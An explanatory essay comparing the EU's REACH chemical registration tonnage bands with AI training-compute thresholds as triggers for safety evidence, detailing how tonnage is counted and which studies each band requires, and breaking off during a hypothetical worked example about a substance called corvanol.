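# REACH tonnage bands and AI compute thresholds: two ways of scaling the duty to produce safety evidence

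## What REACH registration and AI compute thresholds do

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemical safety. Companies that make or import a chemical substance must find out what it can do to people and the environment and file the results with a public agency. How much they must find out depends largely on how many tonnes they make or import in a year. Similarly, several newer laws on artificial intelligence require a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation to evaluate it, report on it, or both. Legislators in both fields faced the problem that nobody knows how dangerous a new product is until someone has paid to study it, and studying every product in full would cost far more than most of them warrant.

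### Registration under REACH

REACH is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), in force since 2007. Its first article makes manufacturers, importers and industrial users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm health or the environment. Its stated basis is the precautionary principle, which roughly means that authorities may act against a possible danger before scientists have settled how serious it is.

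Under Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", a company may not manufacture a substance in the EU or sell it there without a registration where the law requires one. Article 6 generally requires registration at one tonne or more a year, counted separately for each manufacturer or importer. The *Guidance on registration* (2021), from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), says a company needs its registration number before it starts to make, import or sell the substance. REACH created ECHA to run the system. A company that has filed a registration is called a registrant.

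REACH does not require every substance to be registered. A firm that makes 900 kilograms of a substance a year does not have to register it, however toxic it is, although other parts of the law, such as bans, can still apply. Waste and radioactive substances fall outside REACH. Polymers, which include most plastics, need no registration of their own, and uses in medicines and food are exempt. Some substances already well known to pose minimal risk are also exempt. EU-OSHA's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, a summary by the EU's agency for safety at work, gives water and sugar as examples.

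The duty to register also depends on a company's place in the supply chain. A company that buys registered pigments and solvents inside the EU and blends them into paint is a "downstream user" and does not have to register them. A company that imports the same paint from outside the EU must register each substance in it that reaches a tonne a year, unless the foreign supplier has appointed a representative in the EU to do so.

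The registrant files a dossier that identifies the company and the substance, describes how the company makes the substance and what people use it for, proposes a hazard classification and label, advises on safe use, and summarises the available studies. From 10 tonnes a year, the dossier must normally also include a chemical safety report, which records the registrant's own assessment of the dangers. For some of the most demanding studies, the company first files a testing proposal and waits for approval. The company does not always need a new experiment, because Article 13 also allows cell-based tests, computer models and data from chemically similar substances, under conditions.

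Companies that register the same substance generally submit the hazard data together. One of them, the lead registrant, files the studies for the group, and each of the others adds its own identity and uses. This spreads the cost and spares laboratory animals, because companies don't need to repeat each other's tests.

ECHA checks every dossier for completeness. It can then run a compliance check to see whether the contents meet the legal requirements, and it decides on testing proposals. National authorities look more closely at selected substances. Much of the information goes into a public database, which the European Commission's *REACH Regulation* overview describes as a source of hazard information for consumers and professionals. A registration number means that a company has filed the evidence, not that the substance is safe. If the evidence raises concerns, the authorities have to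 use other powers in the law to restrict the substance or require prior permission for its use.

The burden of proof therefore lies with companies, as ECHA put it in a 2015 factsheet. It is less clear how heavy that burden is in practice. *No data, no market… really?*, a study of how REACH works, found that regulators and industry compromise systematically. Companies hold most of the information and resources, so the authorities need their cooperation, and the study treats the weakening of the "no data, no market" principle as a concession made to secure it. A duty to produce evidence is only as useful as the regulator's ability to judge that evidence, including evidence from AI developers.

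### Hazard, exposure and risk

Many drain cleaners contain sodium hydroxide (caustic soda), which burns skin and can cause blindness. This capacity to harm is its hazard, and it is the same in every bottle of a given strength. Exposure is contact with the chemical, such as when it splashes on a hand or a child opens the bottle and touches the liquid. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on both hazard and exposure. A child-resistant cap lowers the risk by making exposure less likely, but it doesn't change the hazard. A mild irritant that millions of people touch can therefore do more total harm than a strong poison that never leaves a sealed reactor.

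In a chemical safety assessment under REACH, the registrant first assesses hazards to human health, physical hazards such as flammability, hazards to the environment, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. The registrant must estimate exposure and characterise the risk only if the results are bad enough, for instance if the substance meets the criteria for classification as dangerous.

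REACH uses tonnage as a rough measure of exposure to decide how much a company must learn about a substance's hazards. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that the data requirements rise with volume because volume gives an indication of the potential for exposure. They also give a practical reason for the lower limit: companies above a certain volume can bear the cost of the assessment. Neither reason depends on toxicity. The hundredth tonne of a solvent is as toxic as the first, but by then more people may come into contact with the solvent and there is more revenue to pay for studies.

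### Training compute

A developer trains an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training the model. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.)

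For the language models that matter most here, a standard approximation gives the total from two other figures:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the adjustments. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) puts its training data at about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and below the 10^26 in the US executive order of 2023. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more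 than 300 years to reach 10^25, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the main reasons for legislators to consider the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, can be measured by developers early in the model's life, and can be verified by outsiders. The paper also describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk that is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but a poor basis on its own for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

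McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to sort models by testing directly for dangerous abilities, but in 2024 they judged that the tests were not yet good enough. They proposed using training compute, the amount of training data and model size instead. They expected the thresholds to need repeated revision, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

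### The common structure and the main difference

Underneath, the two devices are the same. Each starts from a quantity that a company can measure cheaply, since a chemical firm knows what it made and imported, and an AI developer knows roughly how much computing it has paid for. The law sets one or more thresholds on that quantity, and crossing a threshold is the trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. The duty is to produce evidence. In symbols, if *x* is the quantity, *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … are the thresholds and *D*₁, *D*₂, … are the packages of evidence attached to them, then a company owes

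$$\text{Duty}(x) = \bigcup_{i:\, t_i \le x} D_i$$

that is, every package whose threshold it has reached. REACH has four thresholds, at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and the packages accumulate. Annex VI has a note on this, which appears online as REACHOnline's *Guidance note on fulfilling the requirements of Annexes VI to XI*: at each new tonnage level the registrant adds the requirements of the next annex to those below. AI laws have so far used fewer steps.

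In both cases *x* is a measurable proxy for something that matters more, and it will sometimes mislead. A very toxic substance can be sold in small amounts, and a small model can be dangerous in a narrow field. McKernon and colleagues allowed for such models by proposing a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP but a lower one of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from fields such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks.

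The main difference is in what the companies count. Tonnes measure what reaches the market, and compute measures what went into development. REACH has a market-volume trigger, while the AI laws have a development-input trigger. (Strictly, REACH also covers substances that a company makes in the EU and exports, so "market" is a slight simplification.)

A company that sells 5 tonnes of a solvent one year and 50 the next has more duties under REACH in the second year, even though the solvent has not changed. A model's training compute, by contrast, is fixed when training ends, whether ten people or a hundred million use the model afterwards.

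REACH also largely avoids requiring registration during research and development, the stage that compute measures. The legislators reasoned that scientific research normally uses less than a tonne of a substance a year and so needs no exemption. For larger amounts used to develop a product or process, Article 9 suspends the duty to register for five years, provided the company notifies ECHA, which can attach conditions and extend the period. A chemical firm can therefore spend ten years and a large sum developing a new substance without having to register it, whereas an AI developer can cross a compute threshold before it has any customers.

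A second difference follows from the first. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, whereas compute is a proxy for capability, which is the closest thing an AI model has to a hazard. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP to train a model, that figure supports a rough guess at how the model will perform in tests, and the tests can show the guess to be wrong. Knowing that a company sells 500 tonnes of a substance doesn't help predict the results of a toxicity study, and the study can't show that tonnage was a bad guide to exposure because it measures toxicity.

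### Earlier comparisons

Few people have compared chemical and AI regulation, and most have done so in passing. Dodds's (2020) blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a thought experiment that did not claim to be thoroughly researched, suggested that companies might register AI systems for well-defined uses such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, test them under agreed protocols, and share data and costs. The system's use would have triggered the duty, with no threshold of volume or computation. Cost sharing was much of the appeal, but it would work poorly for the largest models, because no two developers make the same model in the way that two firms can make the same methanol and share the cost of one study. Dodds acknowledged that the scheme would work best for systems with similar data requirements, and that there might be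 few of those.

McKernon and colleagues probably give the most developed treatment. They list REACH among the precedents for a national register of AI models, alongside American registers for drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Their one paragraph on REACH mentions the one-tonne threshold, but they discuss their compute threshold much later, in a separate discussion of which models should qualify. Their proposal would demand much less than REACH, because developers would mainly report information they already have, whereas a REACH registrant may have to pay for new studies.

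*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) makes a narrower legal comparison, using REACH's distinction between scientific research and product-oriented research to help interpret the EU AI Act. On that reading, work to scale up a model's capabilities or improve a training pipeline could count as product-oriented. Tonnage is relevant to this comparison only because REACH assumes that scientific research stays below a tonne.

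In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) ranked US federal agencies by how useful they might be as case studies for AI, using measures such as staff expertise and fines against large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the combined score of the Federal Reserve in second place. They left the case studies to others, and their ranking did not include ECHA because it covered only US agencies.

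Drug approval has attracted more attention than chemicals regulation as a model for AI regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and a co-author (2024) found several problems with applying it to AI, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. The AI Now Institute (2024) likewise treated the US Food and Drug Administration as a source of lessons rather than a model to copy.

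The closest argument to "no data, no market" comes from international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissenting opinion in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which reasoned that the party behind a threat often holds most of the information about it and should therefore bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this would keep products off the market until their developers fully understand the possible adverse effects. REACH is less demanding, since a registrant must supply only the evidence required for its tonnage.

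No detailed comparison of tonnage bands with compute thresholds seems to exist, so one has to start from the two bodies of law themselves.

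## How tonnes are counted and a band assigned

Under Article 12 of REACH, a company's tonnage band depends on the total amount of a substance it makes and imports in a calendar year. Each band includes its lower limit, so a company that imports exactly 100 tonnes is in the band from 100 to 1,000, and a company that imports 99 is in the one below. The standard information requirements are the same throughout a band, so importers of 11 and 99 tonnes must provide the same data.

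Adding up the tonnage is harder than it sounds because REACH excludes some tonnes and divides the rest between companies mostly without regard to where the substance ends up.

### Which tonnes count

Many substances are imported in mixtures. Suppose a company imports 400 tonnes of paint containing 5% of a solvent, and 300 tonnes of an adhesive whose supplier will say only that it contains between 10% and 30% of the same solvent. The paint contributes 20 tonnes of solvent. For the adhesive, ECHA tells importers to assume the highest possible content, which is 90 tonnes, so the total is 110 tonnes and the company falls in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. If the adhesive actually contains 10%, the company is importing only 50 tonnes of solvent, and would have been in the 10 to 100 tonne band had the supplier disclosed the exact figure.

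For finished objects, which REACH calls articles, the substance counts only if the object is meant to release it, as a scented toy releases perfume. In that case the whole content counts, including the part that never escapes. ECHA gives the example of a company that imports three kinds of article, each containing 60 tonnes of a substance. One kind is not meant to release any, and the other two release 40 and 10 tonnes. The company has to register 120 tonnes, although only 50 come out. (If someone has already registered the substance for that use, the company doesn't have to register it at all.)

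A company subtracts the tonnes that go to exempt uses from its total. In another of ECHA's examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, of which 70 go into medicines. Only the other 50 count, so the company is in the 10 to 100 tonne band. A company that makes 11 tonnes of a substance and uses 2 of them for product development registers 9, which also puts it below the 10-tonne threshold for a chemical safety report.

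The largest subtractions are often for intermediates, substances that a company makes to turn into something else. REACH does not apply to an intermediate that stays inside the reactor and its pipework. If the company stores it in a tank or ships it to another site, the company must still register it from one tonne, but can submit a limited set of information if everyone who makes or uses the intermediate does so under "strictly controlled conditions", which essentially means keeping it contained throughout. A registrant that can't confirm those conditions must submit the standard data. ECHA gives the example of a company that makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance and uses 1,700 of them as a strictly controlled intermediate. The company reports both amounts, but the remaining 600 tonnes determine its band, so it avoids the requirements that begin at 1,000. Subtracting intermediates probably makes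 tonnage a better guide to exposure, since few people come into contact with a chemical that stays in sealed equipment.

### Whose tonnes they are

REACH counts tonnes by legal entity. A company adds together the tonnes from all its factories and branch offices, because they have no separate legal existence. Subsidiaries are separate legal entities, so two subsidiaries of the same group each file for their own tonnes. If two registrants with 60 tonnes each merge, the combined company has 120 tonnes and moves up a band, even though nobody is making or using more of the substance.

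The importer can be hard to identify. In one of ECHA's examples, company A orders 8 tonnes of a substance from company B, a distributor in another EU country. B chooses to buy from a manufacturer outside the EU, which ships the goods directly to A. The customs papers name A as the recipient, but B decided to buy from outside the EU, so B is the importer and has to register.

Counting by company has its largest effect when several firms import the same substance. Suppose five unrelated importers each bring in 90 tonnes of a solvent a year. Together they put 450 tonnes on the market, yet each owes only the data for 10 to 100 tonnes. A single importer of 450 tonnes would also owe the requirements of Annex IX, which start at 100. Other commercial arrangements for the same 450 tonnes give one result or the other:

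| How 450 tonnes a year reach the EU | Registrations | Band of each, in tonnes | Annexes that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated importers, 90 tonnes each | 5 | 10 to 100 | VII and VIII |
| Five subsidiaries of one group, 90 tonnes each | 5 | 10 to 100 | VII and VIII |
| One importer with five sites, 90 tonnes each | 1 | 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX |
| Five importers, all supplied by one foreign manufacturer that has appointed an "only representative" | 1 | 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX |
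| Five foreign manufacturers, 90 tonnes each, sharing an only representative | 5 | 10 to 100 | VII and VIII |

An only representative is a person or company in the EU that a foreign manufacturer appoints to take over its importers' registration duties. The representative registers everything covered by its agreement with that manufacturer as one quantity, so the appointment can put a substance in a higher band. A representative who works for several manufacturers must register separately for each and doesn't combine their tonnes.

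Workers and rivers are exposed to the same 450 tonnes in every row of the table. The count can therefore greatly understate total exposure when many firms share a market. Twenty importers of 99 tonnes each would bring in 1,980 tonnes, nearly twice the highest threshold in REACH, without any reaching 100. The other reason the legislators gave for using volume was to reflect what a company can afford. Counting by company makes more sense for that purpose, since each importer has only the sales from 99 tonnes to pay for studies.

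One might expect joint submission to solve this, but companies that register together share data and costs without adding up their tonnes. The lead registrant has to file the data for the highest band that any member of the group occupies, even if its own band is lower. If *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *qₙ* are the yearly tonnages of the *n* registrants, the standard data available on the substance depend on

$$\max(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n) \quad \text{and not on} \quad q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$$

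None of the five importers exceeds 90 tonnes, so their joint dossier stops at Annex VIII. If a sixth company joins with 110 tonnes, the dossier must cover Annex IX as well. The sixth company must provide the additional studies, but all six benefit from the results because the group normally files a single hazard classification. Joint submission therefore works well when a substance has at least one large producer, but it doesn't increase the evidence required when a large market has only small producers.

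### When volume rises or falls

The tonnage given at registration is a forecast. Under REACH Online's *ANNEX VI*, the registrant gives an "estimated quantity" for the calendar year of the registration. A company that starts production late in the year can use its forecast for the next full year, so it doesn't have to update the figure almost immediately. After registering, a company has to track what it actually makes and imports.

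REACH used to have a separate rule for "phase-in" substances, most of which were on the European market before the law took effect. Under Article 3(30), in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2015), a company that had made or imported such a substance for at least three consecutive years used its average tonnage over the three preceding calendar years. The last registration deadline for these substances passed in May 2018. In its *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025), Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, now tells companies to use only the previous calendar year. A company that imported 60, 80 and 130 tonnes in successive years would have stayed in the 10 to 100 band under the old rule, because its average was 90, but under the current rule the 130 tonnes put it in the band above. The average could also keep a company in a high band for a while after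 its sales had collapsed.

When a registrant reaches a higher band, Article 12(2) requires it to inform ECHA immediately of the additional information it needs. It does this through an inquiry, which also puts it in touch with companies that may already have the data. Article 22(1)(c) then requires it to update its registration "without undue delay". For years nobody had defined that phrase. According to Cefic, national authorities and ECHA became concerned in 2017 and 2018 about whether companies were updating their dossiers promptly, and in 2020 the European Commission set deadlines:

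- If the data already exist, the registrant has three months from reaching the higher band to submit the update.
- If it needs new studies under Annex VII or VIII, it has three months to begin negotiations with a laboratory, and another three to update the dossier once it has the final results.
- If it lacks studies under Annex IX or X, it has six months from identifying the need to submit testing proposals, or twelve if the proposals are part of a testing strategy for a group of similar substances.

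The company may keep making or importing the larger amount as long as it meets these deadlines. This departs considerably from "no data, no market". A new registrant has to file before it can start, whereas a company that grows from 90 tonnes to 110 can sell the extra 20 first and supply the evidence later. The three-month limits for laboratory work under Annexes VII and VIII also exclude the time the tests take. The evidence therefore lags behind the volume that requires it, but halting a growing business while it waits for a laboratory would be hard to justify when the substance was already on sale.

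A registrant whose volume falls into a lower band has to report the change without undue delay, but the Commission set no fixed deadline because the fall might be temporary. Cefic advises companies to track their volumes automatically and review every band at least once a year. Companies have a reason to report a lower band, since it can reduce what ECHA asks for in a compliance check. If production or imports stop or drop below one tonne, the company has three months to notify ECHA, which normally marks the registration as inactive. The company can reactivate it later.

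### Who checks the figure

The registrant calculates its own tonnage and declares its band. ECHA then checks the dossier for completeness, partly with software and partly by hand, and replies within three weeks. If something is missing, the registrant generally has four months and one opportunity to supply it. If the dossier is still incomplete after that, ECHA rejects the submission.

Article 20(2) limits the check to whether the required information is present, and excludes its quality and adequacy. ClientEarth's *10 years in* (2017), a report from an environmental law group, says that ECHA's early checks used software that tested only whether each field contained characters and would have accepted a random string of letters. Companies could run the same test themselves and adjust the entries until the dossier passed. ECHA has since added manual checks by its staff.

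Those checks make it harder to submit gibberish, but they probably do little to catch a false tonnage. The declared band determines which studies a dossier must contain, so if a company imports 450 tonnes, declares 90 and files everything required for 10 to 100, its dossier will look complete. ECHA's guidance describes no step at which its staff compare the declared band with production records or customs data, and the case of the distributor shows that customs papers don't always name the right company. National enforcement authorities can ask an importer to document its volumes, and the company has to keep the relevant information for ten years after it last made or imported the substance. Inspectors therefore have to find any understatement after ECHA has issued the registration number.

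### What the public can see

Outsiders can't easily check a company's tonnage because Article 118 treats disclosure of the precise figure as normally harmful to the company's commercial interests. ECHA can disclose it only when urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment. A competitor who saw exact figures every year could estimate the company's market share and notice when it lost a large customer. A band reveals much less, because its upper limit is ten times its lower one, but regulators can still use it to determine which data the company must submit.

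Article 119 requires ECHA to publish the "total tonnage band" in which a substance has been registered, unless a company successfully argues for confidentiality. ECHA interprets this as the combined tonnage of all registrants, so it publishes a range for the substance, such as 1 million to 10 million tonnes a year, without showing each company's band.

ClientEarth considers this reading wrong. It points out that the example bands in Article 119 match those in Article 12, which apply to individual companies, and that Article 119 lets the company submitting the information ask for secrecy. Those arguments are reasonable, but its claim that no single company could have a commercial interest in hiding a combined total is less convincing. If a substance has only one registrant, the total is that company's own tonnage, and if it has two, each can subtract its own figure to estimate the other's.

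ClientEarth is still right about the practical effect. For the five solvent importers, the published figure would be a range that includes 450 tonnes. A reader who knew the thresholds might look for the Annex IX studies, find none and suspect the companies of breaking the law. But the same range could also be published for a single importer who owed those studies and had not supplied them. Without the individual bands, a reader could not tell the two cases apart.

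## The studies that each tonnage band adds

REACH sets out its standard information requirements in four cumulative annexes, VII to X, one for each tonnage threshold. For the solvent importers, the Annex IX studies include a 90-day study in rats, a study of pregnant animals and a test of whether the solvent builds up in fish. Beside each study, a second column gives rules for skipping it, replacing it or doing further testing.

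Higher tonnage bands require more studies, and longer ones. At 1 tonne, the studies mostly use cells, bacteria and water fleas, and none normally lasts much more than a month. At 1,000 tonnes, a laboratory may dose rats from before they mate until their offspring are adults. Most of these experiments follow guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries that accept each other's test results.

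### Annex VII: from 1 tonne

Annex VII begins with fourteen physical and chemical properties. Some are dangers in themselves, such as whether the substance explodes or how easily it catches fire. Others help to predict where it will go. A liquid with a high vapour pressure gets into the air that workers breathe, and a very soluble one gets into rivers. To find out whether a substance prefers fat to water, the laboratory shakes it with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat, and measures how it divides between them:

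$$\log K_{ow} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{concentration in octanol}}{\text{concentration in water}}\right)$$

A value of 3 means that the substance is a thousand times more concentrated in the octanol, which suggests that it could build up in fish.

The tests for skin and eye damage normally don't use live animals. Laboratories can, for example, put the substance on skin tissue grown from human cells and measure how many cells survive. Skin allergy (sensitisation) is harder to reproduce in a dish because it involves the immune system. The registrant therefore needs evidence on three steps that lead to it: the substance binding to skin proteins, inflaming skin cells, and activating the cells that alert the immune system. If these methods don't work for the substance or the results are inconclusive, the laboratory tests it on mice.

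The mutation test uses bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them making a nutrient they need. A mutation can repair the defect, so if many more colonies grow on plates with the substance than on plates without it, the substance probably damages DNA. Such damage can lead to cancer, so this test is the closest thing to a cancer test at this level. In the cruder acute toxicity study, laboratory staff give rats a single dose by mouth and watch them for two weeks to find out roughly how much is deadly.

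Annex VII requires three environmental tests. Laboratory staff count how many water fleas stop swimming within two days and measure how much the substance slows the growth of algae. They also mix it with microbes, typically from a sewage works, to see whether it breaks down within 28 days. This test for ready biodegradability is deliberately strict. A substance that passes will almost certainly break down quickly in a river, but one that fails may still break down there more slowly.

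From 1 to 10 tonnes, the registrant describes exposure only in broad categories: whether consumers, professionals or industry use the substance, how it might enter the body, and whether contact is accidental, occasional or frequent. For some older substances at this level, the registrant must submit only the physical and chemical data, if the substance shows none of the warning signs in Annex III.

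### Annex VIII: from 10 tonnes

Bacteria lack the kind of chromosomes animals have, so the bacterial test can miss substances that break them. Annex VIII adds a test on mammalian cells, in which staff look under a microscope for broken chromosomes or for micronuclei, the fragments left outside the nucleus when a damaged cell divides. If both this test and the bacterial one are negative, the registrant adds a test for smaller mutations in mammalian cells, an order ECHA also set out in one of its decisions. A worrying positive result leads to a study in live animals instead.

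The registrant also needs acute toxicity data for a second route, through the skin or the lungs, unless people can be exposed to the substance by only one route. The more important addition is the 28-day repeated-dose study. Laboratory staff give each group of animals, usually rats, a different daily dose for four weeks, examine their blood and organs, and compare them with undosed animals. The main result is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which staff detect no harm.

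In the reproductive screening study, the laboratory doses male and female rats before they mate, and continues to dose the females through pregnancy and the first days of nursing. Staff then count and weigh the pups. The study will detect a substance that makes rats infertile or kills many of their young. It may miss subtler malformations, because nobody examines the pups' skeletons and internal organs in detail, and it ends long before the pups can breed.

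In one environmental test, the laboratory exposes fish to the substance for a few days to find the concentration that kills half of them. Other tests show whether the substance poisons the microbes in sewage works, how quickly it reacts with water and how strongly it sticks to soil.

Article 14 adds the chemical safety assessment at the same threshold. This is where the registrant turns the animal results into limits for people. It divides the NOAEL by several uncertainty factors to get a derived no-effect level, or DNEL:

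$$\text{DNEL} = \frac{\text{NOAEL}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n}$$

One factor allows for differences between rats and people, another for unusually sensitive people, and a third for real exposure lasting longer than the study. The registrant calculates a similar limit for wildlife, called a predicted no-effect concentration, and compares both limits with its estimates of exposure in each use. If estimated exposure exceeds a limit, the registrant has to improve the estimate or recommend measures such as gloves or better ventilation.

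A registrant whose substance isn't classified as hazardous can generally end the safety assessment without estimating exposure. But a substance can go unclassified because none of the studies required at its tonnage band could have shown the harm.

### Annex IX: from 100 tonnes

The procedure changes at 100 tonnes. Under Annexes VII and VIII, the registrant commissions the missing studies and files the results. Under Annexes IX and X, it must submit a testing proposal with a time schedule and wait for ECHA's decision before it starts. If the study would use vertebrates, Article 40 requires ECHA to publish the proposal and give outsiders 45 days to send in data that might make the study unnecessary. After national authorities have had a chance to comment, ECHA can accept or reject the proposal, change the design, or ask for other tests.

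Reviewing testing proposals before the tests begin prevents some needless animal experiments and lets ECHA correct a poor design before the laboratory has used several hundred rats on it. But the evidence arrives even later, since a dossier can be complete with a testing proposal in place of a result.

The main addition for human health is the 90-day study. It resembles the 28-day study but covers about an eighth of a rat's life instead of a twenty-fifth, which is long enough for slower damage to the liver, kidneys or nerves to appear.

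Annex IX also requires a prenatal developmental toxicity study in rats or rabbits. The laboratory doses pregnant animals, removes the fetuses shortly before birth, and examines their skeletons and organs for malformations. Because the study ends before birth, it can't detect effects that appear later, such as learning problems or infertility. Annex IX requires a much larger reproductive study only if earlier results raise concern, such as damage to the testes in the 90-day study.

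If any of the cell or bacterial tests gave a positive result that raises concern, the registrant must now provide a mutation study in live mammals. If that study is also positive, the registrant must normally look for genetic damage in sperm or egg cells, which the animals could pass on to their young.

The environmental studies also get longer. Staff count the offspring that water fleas produce over about three weeks, rather than the fleas that stop swimming. Fish tests follow fish from the egg through early life, or measure how fast juveniles grow. If a substance failed the 28-day breakdown test, the laboratory measures how quickly it disappears from samples of real river water, soil and sediment, and identifies what it turns into. Temperature matters in these tests because microbes work more slowly in a cool river than in a warm laboratory, and in one decision ECHA specified a water temperature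 of 12°C.

In the bioaccumulation study, fish live in water containing a small amount of the substance until its concentration in their bodies levels off. The result is the bioconcentration factor:

$$\text{BCF} = \frac{\text{concentration in the fish}}{\text{concentration in the water}}$$

REACH treats a substance as bioaccumulative if its bioconcentration factor is above 2,000. The registrant can skip the study that measures this factor if other data, such as a low *K*ow, suggest the substance is unlikely to build up. Since a 2021 amendment, a low *K*ow alone has not been enough for substances that gather at surfaces or carry an electric charge in water. Some fluorinated chemicals, for example, attach to proteins in the blood and barely dissolve in fat, so *K*ow is a poor guide to how they behave in an animal.

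### Annex X: from 1,000 tonnes

The prenatal study at 100 tonnes uses one species, either rats or rabbits, and Annex X adds a study in the other. Thalidomide shows why the second species matters. Around 1960, this sedative caused limb malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it. It causes similar malformations in rabbits but hardly any in rats, so a company that tested it only in rats could have concluded that it was safe in pregnancy.

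The extended one-generation reproductive toxicity study also becomes a default requirement. The laboratory doses male and female rats before mating and through pregnancy and nursing, then doses the offspring until they are adults. It also records when the offspring reach puberty, examines their reproductive organs, and measures sperm and hormones. In one decision, ECHA specified ten weeks of dosing before mating, about as long as a rat takes to produce and mature its sperm.

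In the basic version of the study, the offspring do not breed, so staff judge their fertility from organs, hormones and sperm. ECHA can require a further generation only if there is evidence of significant exposure among consumers or professionals and a specific warning sign, such as an indication of hormonal disruption. The study likewise includes groups of offspring for testing the developing brain or immune system only if there is a particular concern.

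Cancer studies are conditional even here. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, the registrant may propose a carcinogenicity study, or ECHA may require one, if two things are true:

- Many people use the substance in ways that spread it widely, or there is evidence of frequent or long-term human exposure.
- The substance is a suspected cause of inheritable mutations, or repeated-dose studies show that it can cause excess cell growth or early changes that precede tumours.

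If a substance is known or presumed to cause inheritable mutations, the law presumes that it can also cause cancer and normally requires no carcinogenicity study. Such a study usually takes two years and several hundred rats, so it is reasonable not to require one for every substance. A repeated-dose study of at least twelve months is also required only under certain conditions.

For the environment, Annex X adds long-term studies on soil animals, plants and sediment organisms where the safety assessment shows a need. It also lists testing for reproductive effects in birds, with a reminder to consider first whether the data on mammals are sufficient.

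| Type of harm | Annex VII (1 tonne) | Annex VIII adds (10 tonnes) | Annex IX adds (100 tonnes) | Annex X adds (1,000 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns, irritation, allergy | Cell, tissue and chemical tests | Live-animal skin and eye tests if the others are inadequate | None | None |
| Single large dose | By mouth | By skin or lungs | None | None |
| Repeated doses | None | 28 days | 90 days | 12 months or more, if conditions are met |
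| Damage to DNA | Bacteria | Mammalian cells | Live animals, after a positive result | Second live-animal study, if conditions are met |
| Cancer | None | None | None | Carcinogenicity study, if conditions are met |
| Fertility and development | None | Screening study | Fetuses of one species; extended study if there is concern | Fetuses of a second species; extended study |
| Harm to water life | Water fleas and algae | Fish, short-term; sewage microbes | Water fleas and fish, long-term | Sediment creatures, if needed |
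| Persistence and build-up | 28-day breakdown test; *K*ow | Reaction with water; sticking to soil | Breakdown in river water, soil and sediment; build-up in fish | Further studies if needed |
| Harm to life on land | None | None | Soil animals, microbes and plants, short-term | Soil animals and plants, long-term, if needed; birds |

A longer study often makes a shorter one unnecessary, so a registrant does not always need every study the table lists up to its band. A registrant can skip the 28-day study if it already has a reliable 90-day study or proposes one, and ECHA's older fact sheet *Repeated Dose Toxicity and Reproductive Toxicity Data* lists cases in which a dossier above 100 tonnes is complete without the 28-day study. A company that enters the market at 500 tonnes may therefore do fewer animal studies than one that grows to that volume.

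This can also leave fertility untested. Annex VIII lets the registrant drop the reproductive screening study if it proposes the prenatal study. But the prenatal study doesn't test whether animals can conceive, since the laboratory starts with pregnant ones. The extended study, which covers fertility, becomes compulsory at 100 tonnes only if an earlier study raises concern. Read literally, the annexes allow a company to register 500 tonnes a year with no study in which dosed animals mate. ECHA may not always accept this. In at least one decision, it requested both the screening and the prenatal study for the same substance.

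### A substance that grows from 5 to 5,000 tonnes

Suppose a company invents a liquid additive for wood coatings called corvanol, which has several harmful effects that nobody knows about yet. It irritates eyes, and after about two months of daily doses it fills rats' livers with fat. It causes malformations in rabbit fetuses but not in rat fetuses, and it delays puberty in animals exposed to it in the womb. Old rats develop liver tumours from it, although it doesn't damage DNA. Low concentrations don't kill water fleas but do stop them from reproducing.

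**At 5 tonnes a year**, the company carries out the Annex VII studies. The results suggest that corvanol is a mild irritant. The eye test is positive, so the label warns of eye irritation. The bacteria show no extra mutations, the rats survive a single large dose, and the water fleas are still swimming after two days.

At **50 tonnes**, the mammalian cell tests are negative. In the 28-day study, rats show no harm at 120 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, because the liver damage takes twice as long as the study to develop. The screening study also finds no harm, since the rat pups look normal and the experiment ends well before puberty. To calculate the DNEL for its safety assessment, the company divides 120 by 10 for the difference between rats and people, by another 10 for sensitive people, and by 6 because 28 days is much shorter than a lifetime. The result is 0.2 milligrams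 per kilogram a day.

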